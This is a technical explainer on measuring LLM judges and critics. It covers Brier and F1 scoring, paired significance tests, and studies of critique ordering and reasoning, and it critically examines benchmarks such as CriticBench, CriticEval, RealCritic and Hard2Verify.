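Some judges estimate how likely the task is to succeed from a given point. The tester can compare such a prediction $p_i$ with what happened when the agent ran on from there, writing $y_i = 1$ for success and $0$ for failure. The Brier score is the average squared gap, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If the true chance of success is $V$, the expected score of a prediction $p$ is

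$$(p - V)^2 + V(1 - V)$$

When the true chance is 50%, a judge that predicts 70% scores $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$ on average, and a perfect judge still scores 0.25. The 0.25 comes from luck in the outcomes and is the same for every arm, so it cancels when the tester compares two arms on the same continuations. To score the step value itself, the tester subtracts the judge's prediction before the step from its prediction after it, then squares the difference between this predicted change and the measured change.

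For a judge that answers only "correct" or "wrong", the Brier score equals the error rate. Running the judge many times and taking the share of "wrong" verdicts gives a usable probability. If the judge writes a critique first, each run must include a new one, because the model's confidence after a single critique mostly reflects what that critique argued.

### A paired test on the same steps

All the arms judge the same steps, and the significance test should make use of that. Suppose two arms judge 500 steps with these invented results:

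| | Verdict-only right | Verdict-only wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Critique-first right** | 370 | 50 |
| **Critique-first wrong** | 30 | 50 |

Verdict-only is right on 400 steps (80%) and critique-first on 420 (84%). The 420 steps on which both arms were right or both were wrong carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test looks at the other 80. If the critique made no difference, these should split about evenly, and the test statistic is

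$$z = \frac{50 - 30}{\sqrt{50 + 30}} = 2.24$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025 (an exact binomial test gives about 0.03). Treating the two arms as separate samples of 500 steps would give $z = 1.65$ and a p-value of about 0.10, so ignoring the pairing could hide a real gain.

A confidence interval for the difference in F1 can be computed by resampling whole agent runs, which accounts for the fact that steps from the same run are not independent and that F1 is not a simple average over steps. Each resample draws runs at random with replacement, keeps every arm's verdicts on each one, and recomputes the difference. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. Judges also often give different verdicts when run twice on the same step. Running the verdict-only arm a second time shows how many of the 80 disagreements would have arisen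 without a critique.

### What happened when researchers changed the order

Zhang and colleagues tested the three orders directly. Two small Qwen models answered questions in medicine and science. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, then decided whether each answer met a given criterion, such as telling an unconscious patient to go to hospital. This gave eight settings, one for each combination of answering model, judge and subject.

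Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate order in five of them. Compared with giving the critique first, it had a higher true-positive rate and a lower true-negative rate, where "positive" means that the answer did well on the criterion. The verdict-first judges therefore recognized more of the good answers but missed more of the faults. For error detection, this means lower recall and fewer false alarms.

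Such a shift can raise accuracy without any gain in skill. Suppose 70% of answers meet their criterion, and a judge is right on 80% of those that do and 80% of those that don't. If it becomes more lenient and is now right on 86% of the first group and 70% of the second, its accuracy rises from 80% to 81.2%, even though the average of the two rates falls to 78%.

Five out of eight is also weak evidence. If order made no difference and the settings were independent, any given order would come out best in five or more settings about 9% of the time. But the settings share judges and answering models, so they aren't independent.

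The labels limit the result further. They are majority votes of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so "accurate" means "in agreement with most of these three". If the three make the same mistake, a critique that led the judge to the right verdict would be counted as leading it to a wrong one. One of the three also comes from the same family as one of the judges. Human labels for even a few hundred of the criteria on which the output orders give different verdicts would help.

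Besides accuracy, the study used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether each critique supported its verdict. Verdict-first did better than critique-first in seven of eight settings. This is unsurprising, because a judge that already has a verdict can write a critique to fit it, even if the verdict is wrong. Verdict-only judges gave the most repeatable answers.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train the answering models. Verdict-first judging produced the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was largest with the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty critique and then follow it. That is a plausible reason for verdict-first to beat critique-first, but it can't explain why verdict-first also tended to beat verdict-only, since neither puts a critique before the verdict. On one medical test set, the trained model scored 0.275 with verdict-first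 judging, 0.266 with critique-first and 0.257 with verdict-only. The widest gap is between verdict-first and verdict-only, so it must come from prompt wording or chance. Either could also explain the smaller gap between verdict-first and critique-first.

GPT-OSS-20B is built to reason before it answers, so its verdict-first runs are a clean control only to the extent that this reasoning was off.

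### Judges with and without reasoning

Studies of private reasoning have found larger effects. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used three small Qwen3 models that can answer with or without "thinking" first. The judges chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences, and saw every pair in both orders. These are the percentages correct for the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters:

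| Judging method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| No thinking, several runs combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| No thinking, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

The second row comes close to the equal-computation control, though it favors the non-thinking judge by giving it more computation. Combining runs gained about one point for three times the computation, while thinking gained more than ten points for less than twice the computation. More computation is not enough by itself, so the gain must depend on the judge being able to use its earlier working. The study doesn't establish whether a short critique would do as well as a long private trace.

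Thinking barely changed the two smaller models' accuracy on safety (47.8% to 48.1%, and 71.6% to 71.7%). The smallest stayed below 50% on hard chat with or without thinking, which is worse than guessing. On safety, a written rubric helped the two larger models more than thinking did. Judging whether a refusal was appropriate depends largely on knowing the policy, which a judge can't deduce if it hasn't been given it.

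Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison across three benchmarks. Reasoning raised accuracy at every size:

| Qwen3 judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Tokens used, relative to no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6 times |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6 times |

The amount of computation looks far higher in this study than in the earlier one, partly because this study counts generated tokens, while Jayarao and colleagues counted all the arithmetic, including that used to process the prompt. Researchers who run an equal-computation control have to state which measure they are equalizing.

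Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. In one example, the judges compared two answers to the question of how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The non-reasoning judge preferred the more detailed answer, which was wrong, while the reasoning judge worked out the correct count of eight. In another example, a medical question about testing the sense of vibration, the non-reasoning judge chose correctly, but the reasoning judge considered the proper pitch of the tuning fork and chose the wrong answer.

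A router that chose when to reason gives some idea of how often this happens. It chose between two Llama-based judges, one that reasoned and one that didn't. Always using the reasoning judge gave the right answer 79.9% of the time, while the router reached 80.9% at about 30% lower cost. The reasoning judge must therefore have been wrong on some items that the other judge got right.

Both of this study's prompts ask the judge to explain itself before giving a verdict, so even the "non-reasoning" judge wrote a short critique first. The table therefore measures the benefit of adding long reasoning to a short explanation, and the study does not isolate critiques from hidden reasoning. It also had no voting arm to match the extra tokens used by the long reasoning.

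*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency instead of accuracy, for example whether a judge kept its preference when two answers swapped places. Deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent. Asking them to write their own scoring rubric helped more, reducing this kind of inconsistency by 16.1%. Consistency tracked accuracy well across models on two other benchmarks, but it can't replace accuracy as a measure, because a judge that keeps making the same mistake is also consistent.

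### Step judges trained with and without rationales

The studies above had judges rate whole answers. The closest comparison for individual steps comes from Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in two ways. One version gives a verdict on each step. The other writes a rationale before each verdict. The training labels came from a larger model, and the researchers varied how carefully they had produced them. These are the scores on ProcessBench:

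| How the larger model produced the labels | F1, verdicts only | F1, rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Given the correct final answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then self-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The version without rationales scored higher every time, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. It used less computation, so extra computation can't explain the gap, but training might. The rationale version had to learn to reproduce long passages in which the verdicts were only a few words, so it may have learned less about the verdicts themselves. The result therefore applies to judges trained this way, and doesn't show whether a given judge would do better by skipping its rationale.

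The ranking reversed when the two judges supplied the reward for training another model to solve mathematics problems. The model trained with the rationale judge averaged 47.4% on six tests, against 44.1% with the verdict-only judge. *ScalePRM* attributes this to the richer feedback in the rationales, but in this comparison the model being trained never received them. Its reward was based only on the judge's final yes or no on the whole solution and a format check. If the rationales helped, it was by improving that final verdict, perhaps on the unusual solutions a model produces when it is trained to earn a judge's approval. ProcessBench instead tests whether a judge can locate the first error in ordinary solutions. A tester should therefore measure the effect of critiques on the same kind of verdict, and the same kind of work, that the judge will be used for.

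## CriticBench: testing critics by their verdicts

A team without its own labeled steps may use a public benchmark of critique ability. Three research groups each named a different benchmark CriticBench between October 2023 and February 2024, so the team should check which one it has found.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) first used the name CriticBench, in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. They collected about 3,000 answers that Google's PaLM 2 models had given to school mathematics problems, coding tasks and questions that play on common misconceptions, favoring convincing mistakes over obvious ones. A judge had to write an analysis of each answer and then say whether it was correct. Luo and colleagues scored only this final judgment, "disregarding the correctness of the intermediate analysis". They argued that models whose reasoning is right also tend to reach the right final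 answer. That argument is weaker for judging than for solving problems, because a model can guess a two-way verdict correctly half the time but can rarely guess the answer to a mathematics problem. On code, the strongest PaLM 2 model was right 54.14% of the time, so many of its correct verdicts were probably guesses.

Two 2024 papers introduced benchmarks called *CriticBench*. Lan and colleagues renamed theirs CriticEval in a later version, which also grades the text of critiques. From here on, "CriticBench" means the benchmark by Lin, Gou and colleagues, because they released their data and other researchers have since examined it.

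### From 15 datasets to one score

Lin and colleagues took questions from 15 datasets in five areas: mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates), coding, and algorithmic tasks (such as counting the objects in a list). Eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families answered them, and 3,825 of their responses went into the benchmark.

Each response has a single label, correct or wrong. A program first compared the final answer with the answer key, then GPT-4 assessed the response, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. In one such case, the question asked how long two machines need to make ten yo-yos if one makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9. The right option was C, 36 minutes, but a model answered "C) 120". The program marked the response correct because the letter matched, GPT-4 marked it wrong, and the human reviewer agreed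 with GPT-4. GPT-4 also scored highest as a judge, and its part in the labeling may have helped it a little.

Lin and colleagues tested 17 models on up to three tasks:

1. **Generation:** the model answers the question itself.
2. **Critique:** it judges whether a stored response is correct.
3. **Correction:** it revises the response in the light of its own critique.

CriticBench scores generation and correction by accuracy. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 74.33% of the questions correctly, and its revisions raised the share of correct responses from 48.37% to 69.96%. Only three other models raised that share, none by more than three percentage points.

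The critique score is the ordinary F1 score for detecting wrong responses, and it depends only on the judge's verdicts. A judge that calls the yo-yo response "wrong" gets full credit whether it explains that the two machines work at the same time or complains that the response is too short. The critique score therefore measures the judge's accuracy on whole responses, not its legibility.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They settled for verdicts because detailed grading criteria differ from task to task, human grading is expensive, and GPT-4's grades may be wrong or biased.

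*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how often a correct verdict comes with a bad critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued responses to 100 of CriticBench's mathematics problems, and graduate students read the critiques. The verdict matched the label 81.3% of the time, but 26.0% of all the critiques had a matching verdict and poor reasoning, meaning that they missed the real error in a wrong response or invented one in a correct response. So about a third of the correct verdicts came with a bad critique, close to the share that Pisupati and colleagues found for judges of agents' steps.

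The same study is less useful on wrong verdicts. When a verdict was wrong, the students marked its critique down only for contradicting the verdict. They would have rated a critique that exposed the judge's mistake as low quality, even though a checker needs that kind of critique.

Very different judges can also look alike when they are compared only by their verdicts. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini on the advertisements held across the whole test by Wang and colleagues, where the two had similar verdict accuracy but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones almost 50% less.

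### The judge that rejects everything

Lin and colleagues compare each critique score with 50.80, the score for random flagging. This baseline is too easy to beat. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that are wrong, and suppose a judge flags a random share $f$ of all responses. Its precision is $\pi$ and its recall is $f$, so

$$F1 = \frac{2\pi f}{\pi + f}$$

In CriticBench, 51.63% of the responses are wrong. A judge that flags by coin flip therefore scores

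$$\frac{2 \times 0.5163 \times 0.5}{0.5163 + 0.5} = 0.508$$

which is the published baseline. Lin and colleagues don't give the score for a judge that flags every response, but it follows from the same error rate:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5163 \times 1}{0.5163 + 1} = 0.681$$

This judge has no skill either, yet it scored 68.1, higher than 15 of the 17 models did with any prompt they received. GPT-4 scored higher than the judge with all three prompts, and GPT-3.5 did with one, scoring 69.94.

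The problem affects the paper's conclusions. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to critique, scored 65.29, and Lin and colleagues take its lead over GPT-3.5 as proof that such training works. It may well work, but the score alone can't rule out that training mainly made Auto-J more likely to reject responses, which would also have given it a high score.

Comparisons between subjects have a similar weakness, because the error rate varies by subject. In the table below, the "flag everything" column follows from the error rates, and the last two columns give the published scores for prompts that included worked examples.

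| Area | Responses that are wrong | Random flagging | Flag everything | Average model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.5% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 48.3 | 92.6 |
| Coding | 62.9% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 49.2 | 91.4 |
| Commonsense | 44.0% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic | 34.5% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 90.8 |
| Algorithmic | 34.0% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 63.5 |

The average model scored 21 points lower on algorithmic tasks than on mathematics. Random flagging also scores 17 points lower on algorithmic tasks, so much of the gap may come from the mix of correct and incorrect responses. The models still look weaker on algorithmic tasks, where they scored about 14 points below random flagging, compared with 9 in mathematics.

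### Why scores fell when judges wrote an analysis first

Ten of the models judged the responses under two prompts without worked examples. The "answer only" prompt ended where the verdict should go, and the "analysis first" prompt requested an analysis and then a verdict. This looks like the test of output order described earlier. The analysis seems to have hurt performance, since seven of the ten models scored lower with it.

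| Judge | Answer only | Analysis first | Analysis first, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| Vicuna-33b | 23.96 | 45.64 | 51.83 |
| Vicuna-13b | 40.99 | 11.84 | 46.05 |
| Average of the ten models | 48.19 | 41.02 | 51.38 |

The two prompts differed in more than whether they asked for an analysis first. The analysis-first prompt also required a reply in JSON, a strict data format that small models of the time could easily get wrong. The answer-only prompt told the judge to look for problems and "finally" give a verdict, so some judges may have written an analysis anyway. The average was higher with worked examples, which also put an analysis before the verdict, than with the answer-only prompt. But examples also show a judge which answers to mark wrong, and Lin and colleagues didn't test examples without an analysis.

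The flagging threshold moved as well. Vicuna-13b flagged 22.04% of responses when it gave only an answer and 4.8% when it wrote an analysis first. With so few flags, it could not have scored well however good they were. If every one had been right, its F1 would have been

$$\frac{2 \times 0.048}{0.048 + 0.5163} = 0.170$$

Random flagging at the same two rates would have scored 30.9 and then 8.8. A judge with no skill would therefore have dropped 22 points, compared with the 29 that Vicuna-13b dropped.

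The F1 scores and flagging rates give precision and recall, assuming that the overall scores pool all the responses, as the random baseline does. Vicuna-13b's precision was about 69% with the first prompt and 70% with the second, while its recall fell from 29% to 6%. Most of the change is therefore in how readily it flagged responses. It may also have become worse at telling right responses from wrong ones, because a judge that flags much less readily should normally become more precise. If suspicion scores for right and wrong responses followed two bell curves of equal width, precision would have risen to about 76%.

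Lin and colleagues give flagging rates only for Vicuna-13b, so we can't repeat this calculation for GPT-4 from the published table. GPT-4's drop of about three points could come from a loss of skill, a stricter or looser threshold, or trouble with the format. CriticBench is weak evidence that writing a critique makes a judge less accurate.

### Old models and memorized questions

The model families in the results all date from 2023 or earlier, and current judges would probably find many of the stored mistakes obvious. Newer models may also have seen the questions in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. CriticBench's 500 questions from the MATH dataset appear to be the same set. Such tests can give false positives and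 miss real overlap, as *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) warns, but there is other evidence of overlap. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found strong signs that four small models had trained on parts of MATH and of GSM8K, another of CriticBench's sources. It found no such signs for a version of GSM8K that differed only in redefined operators.

A judge that remembers the answer to a problem can compare it with the last line of a response and skip the reasoning, which raises its score above what it would get on new problems. Memorization also makes critiques look less useful than they are, since the judge gains little from working through a response when it already has the answer. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* suggests that memorization hid part of the benefit of its reasoning methods in this way.

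The whole-response labels are a bigger obstacle when judging agents. If the refund conversation had only a single "wrong" label, a judge would get full credit even if it objected to the harmless step 1 and missed the payment in step 5.

### Newer benchmarks with labeled steps

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, fix several of these flaws. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from mathematics olympiads held in 2024 or later. Experts spent over 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification. Most of the problems call for a proof, so remembering a final answer doesn't help much. However, models released since then may have trained on the problems and their official solutions, so the protection against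 memorization weakens over time.

The main score, Balanced F1, applies the ProcessBench formula to steps. It is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps that the judge passes and the share of wrong steps that it catches. A judge that flags every step scores 0 because it passes no correct ones. A judge that flags steps by coin flip scores 50, regardless of the share of steps that are wrong.

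GPT-5 scored 85.83 on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.37 and GPT-4.1 scored 24.66. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges fail by approving almost everything. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Another judge, Seed-OSS-36B, approved a step that claimed a general result after proving it for a single input.

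Longer reasoning did help on this benchmark. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its Balanced F1 from 59.69 to 70.93, while taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs barely improved it. This agrees with what Jayarao and colleagues found for whole answers, and it suggests that CriticBench's falling scores were caused more by old models and an awkward prompt than by analysis itself.

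Balanced F1 still depends on both the critic's skill and its flagging threshold. On the figures worked out above, Vicuna-13b's score would have fallen on this measure too, from about 44 to 12. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which tests panels of judges on Hard2Verify, sensibly reports precision and recall alongside balanced F1.

Prompts still matter for recent models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), judges averaged between 76.6% and 87.7% in balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the two shares in Balanced F1. One prompt that made them check a proof step by step cut GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%, possibly because the model objected to local gaps that the rest of the proof resolved. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead of only the position of the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding that error rose from 52.46 to 62.78,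 while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.18 to 33.55. A tester who compares judges with and without critiques should therefore try more than one wording of each prompt.

Two other benchmarks use material closer to an agent's long record. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests critics on the long reasoning of models like OpenAI's o1, and *AgentProcessBench* provides labels for agents' actions. Hard2Verify has carefully made labels, but like CriticBench, it scores only verdicts.

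## CriticEval and other tests of the critique's text

Grading the text of a critique is harder than grading a verdict, because there are many good ways to describe the same mistake. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each critique with a reference critique that people have checked. It covers nine tasks: translation, summarization, question answering, general chat, avoiding harmful replies, solving math problems in words, solving them by writing a program, coding with the results of running the code, and coding without those results.

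CriticEval tests four kinds of critique: giving feedback on one response, comparing two responses, correcting a response, and rating another model's feedback. Giving feedback is the closest to what a step judge does, and Lan and colleagues score it in two ways.

For the verdict score, the model rates each response from 1 to 7, and CriticEval calculates the Spearman correlation between the model's ratings and people's. The correlation is scaled so that 100 means both put the responses in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For the text score, GPT-4-turbo reads the model's written feedback next to the reference feedback and grades it from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8.

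| Critic | Text score | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 63.54 |
| GLM-4 | 7.49 | 69.35 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 5.88 | 42.78 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 51.44 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.12 | 32.79 |
| UltraCM-13B | 4.12 | 21.51 |

The two scores tend to rise together, but they can rank critics differently. Claude-instant-1 scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo on text but lower on verdicts. The same thing happened on the benchmark's separate development set, both on text (5.70 to 5.06) and on verdicts (52.09 to 61.47), so the reversal is probably not due to chance. UltraCM-13B, a small model trained to write critiques, matched Llama-2-70B-Chat on text but did much worse on verdicts.

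These scores don't measure how often a good critique comes with a bad verdict. The sample prompt for verdicts tells the model to give its verdict directly, so the verdict and the written feedback come from separate replies. Measuring how often the two differ in quality would require grading both in the same reply. The verdict score is also unaffected by harshness, since a judge that marked every response one point lower would rank them in the same order. It is therefore closer to a measure of discrimination than of the flagging threshold.

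### What the reference critique adds

To test whether GPT-4-turbo needs the references, Lan and colleagues had it grade critiques by four models with and without a reference for comparison. People rated the same critiques. GPT-4-turbo's grades had a correlation of 66.18 with people's ratings with the reference and 47.26 without it. The average for people was 79.03. A reference barely helped GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker grader, whose correlation was 17.28 with it and 16.38 without.

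One example shows how the reference can change GPT-4's score. A user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and a model replied with a long, repetitive list of vegetables. The only feedback on this reply was "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." GPT-4 gave that feedback 8 out of 10 without the reference and 2 out of 10 with it. The reference described four separate problems and explained how to fix the answer.

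A low text score doesn't necessarily mean that a critique is hard to check. Even when GPT-4 gave the feedback a 2, it rated the sentence as accurate and took marks off for omissions. That is reasonable if the aim is a thorough review, but a person who only has to decide whether the reply was bad could quickly confirm the short sentence.

### GPT-4 as author and grader

GPT-4-turbo also wrote the first drafts of the references. Human annotators then revised 25% of its feedback, 35% of its comparisons and 48% of its corrections. So when GPT-4 is tested as a critic, it grades its own critique against a reference that it probably wrote. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat.

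Language models often favor their own writing, but the evidence here is mixed. When GPT-4 graded corrections, it gave itself 7.69 and scored several other models higher, including Qwen-Max (8.21) and GLM-4 (8.10). However, people had revised the references for corrections most heavily. GPT-4 came first on feedback, where people had revised the references least, even though GLM-4's marks agreed better with people's. We would expect this pattern if unrevised references gave GPT-4 an advantage, but GPT-4 may simply have been better at feedback than at corrections.

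A further check compared GPT-4's grades with human grades on 450 critiques. The correlation was 82.10 on corrections and 70.27 on comparisons, close to the human averages of 87.04 and 76.55. But five other models wrote the critiques, so this check could not show whether GPT-4 grades its own text higher.

Lan and colleagues had the data for a more direct test, because GPT-4 was one of the four models whose feedback people rated. If GPT-4 favors its own critiques, the difference between its grade and the human rating (grade minus rating) should be larger for those critiques than for the other models'. Adding a grader from a different model family would also be a useful precaution.

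### Longer critiques and flawless responses

Graders may also reward length. To check this, Lan and colleagues plotted each model's average grade against the average number of different tokens in its critiques, and found almost no relationship. That is reassuring about comparisons between models, but the grader could still prefer the longer of any two critiques by the same model. The plot could look flat despite this preference if strong critics happened to write briefly and weak critics at length. A more informative test would be to pad a critique with sentences that add no new claim and see whether its grade rises.

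Responses with nothing wrong cause a different problem. The table shows the text scores for feedback on responses of different quality.

| Critic | Poor | Medium | Good | Flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.39 | 8.08 | 7.86 | 6.07 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 6.49 | 5.76 | 5.29 | 6.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.80 | 4.73 | 4.63 | 6.04 |
| Auto-J-13B | 4.87 | 4.38 | 4.24 | 3.10 |

GPT-4-turbo is about two to three points ahead of Claude-instant-1 and GPT-3.5-turbo on flawed responses, but its lead disappears on flawless ones, probably because it keeps finding faults when there are none. The other two score higher on flawless responses than on good ones, as a critic inclined to praise would. These critics may therefore differ partly in how readily they flag faults, which affects the text of a critique as well as its verdict.

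The average text score depends on how many flawless responses the test contains. Most steps in an agent's run are usually fine, so anyone choosing a step judge should look at the last column separately. That column has a weakness on the open-ended tasks, where the "flawless" response is the last of several revisions by GPT-4 and may still contain a fault. A critic that noticed the fault could lose marks for reporting it.

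### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

Another approach is to give the critique to a model, ask it to correct the work, and count how often the correction is right. No one has to decide what a good critique looks like, and in mathematics and coding a program can check the correction.

Lan and colleagues tested how feedback affected models' corrections. In mathematics and coding, an average of 43.66% of corrections were right when the models had human-revised reference feedback, compared with 13.01% when they had their own feedback and 14.44% when they had none. The models' own critiques therefore did not help on average.

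The large gain from the reference feedback is harder to interpret because GPT-4 had the true answers when it drafted that feedback for these tasks. Annotators were told to remove direct mentions of the true solution, but a critique can reveal an answer without naming its source. For example, "The machines work at the same time, so the total is 36 minutes" explains a mistake and also gives the corrector the answer to copy. Lan and colleagues don't report a test for this leakage, so it may explain some of the 29-point gain over no feedback.

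CriticEval also had two models exchange feedback, and these results are cleaner because neither critic had the answer key. Llama-2-70B-Chat got 5.33% of its corrections right with its own feedback and 12.47% with feedback from InternLM2-20B, the better critic by text score. InternLM2-20B fell from 10.33% with its own feedback to 7.15% with Llama's. Better critiques seem to have produced better corrections, but the differences were only three to seven percentage points.

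The risk of leakage is greatest when there are few possible answers. If a question has two options, a critique that says only "wrong" reveals the answer, so the correction score adds no information beyond the verdict score. With four options, the same critique raises a guesser's chance of being right from 25% to 33%.

In RealCritic, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, a model receives a question and someone else's solution, but not the correct answer. It writes a critique and then a corrected solution in the same reply, and scores a point if the final answer is right. The test has 2,093 solutions from eight datasets, and about half of them are correct, so a model that never changed anything would score about 50%. Each model also answered the questions without seeing a solution.

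| Model | Answering from scratch | Critiquing and correcting |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |

Four of the six models would have done at least as well by ignoring the solution and solving the problem themselves. The gain for o1-mini is also doubtful, because its from-scratch average includes a score of 20.1% on a set of college mathematics problems where every other model scored at least 40%. That low score looks more like trouble with the answer format than a lack of ability.

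Even a critic without the answer key can therefore take a shortcut, by solving the problem and then writing a critique to match its own answer. Tang and colleagues looked for replies that solved the problem before criticizing the solution, or that ignored the errors they had just pointed out. Human reviewers checked 100 replies and found that 98 followed the instructions. In those 98, the critique came before the correction in the text, but the correction may not have depended on it. A model such as o1-mini, which reasons privately, could have worked out the answer before it started writing the critique.

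The single score also hides two different abilities. If half of the solutions are wrong, the critic fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share $b$ of the right ones, the score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)$$

A critic that fixes 20% of the incorrect solutions and spoils none of the correct ones scores 60%, the same as one that fixes 60% and spoils 40%. On GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 30.5%, which means it spoiled at least 39% of the correct solutions. All six models scored below the 50% they would have got on this set by leaving every solution unchanged.

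To isolate what the critique contributes, a tester could have one separate model make all the corrections, first with no message, then with only the verdict, and then with both the verdict and the critique. The improvement from the second condition to the third is due to the critique's text. To check whether the critique gives away the answer, the tester could show it to another model without the problem or the solution and ask for the final answer. A critique that doesn't give it away can still be very helpful, because it can identify where the reasoning went wrong.

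Even without leakage, correction scores don't measure how well a step judge explains its verdict on a correct step. They measure only whether the corrector left the work intact, so a critique that clearly explains why the step is right scores no higher than one that just says "correct". This matters because a supervisor spends much of her time on such steps.

### Precision and recall over single claims

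Sun and colleagues' *The Critique of Critique* (2024) introduced MetaCritique, which breaks a critique into individual claims and checks each one. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true. Recall is the share of a reference critique's claims that the critique also makes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the reference critique of the late refund makes four claims: the headphones arrived on 2 March, the refund went out on 14 April, the policy allows 30 days, and the refund was therefore too late. A judge marks the step "wrong" and writes, "The refund on 14 April was too late, and the agent never looked up the customer's account." This critique makes three claims. The first two are true, but the agent did look up the account in step 1. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.57.

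A second judge marks the step "correct" and writes, "Delivery was on 2 March and the refund on 14 April, which is inside the 30-day window." The critique makes four claims: the delivery date, the refund date, the length of the window, and that the refund was inside it. The first three are true and appear in the reference. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75.

The judge with the wrong verdict therefore gets the higher text score. This is only partly a flaw in the method, because the second critique contains the dates a supervisor needs to overturn the verdict. But the count weights the delivery date and the conclusion equally, so the F1 does not measure whether the judge was right.

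Splitting a critique into claims makes it easier to see why it scored badly than a single grade out of 10 does. But the method relies on a language model to split and check the claims, and its recall score is only as good as the reference. Lan and colleagues accept that the method is reliable on the material it was designed for, but question whether it is also reliable for other tasks and kinds of critique.

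### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of o3 and o3-mini appeared earlier, used a similar count to measure what they call rationale consistency. They started with pairs of answers for which experts had recorded which one they preferred and why. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate reasons, dropping vague ones, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons. The judge being tested listed a fixed number of reasons before choosing an answer, and another model matched those reasons to the expert's.

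Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the expert's, which stops a broad remark such as "the first answer ignores the instructions" from earning credit several times. Let $n_k$ be the number of expert reasons in case $k$, and $S_k$ the highest total matching score under this rule. Each match is worth between 0 and 1. Rationale consistency over $N$ cases is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

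In the advertisement example, this measure gives o3 a score of 3/4 and o3-mini a score of 0. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. The measure also separated models whose verdicts were similarly accurate. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave far fewer of the experts' reasons.

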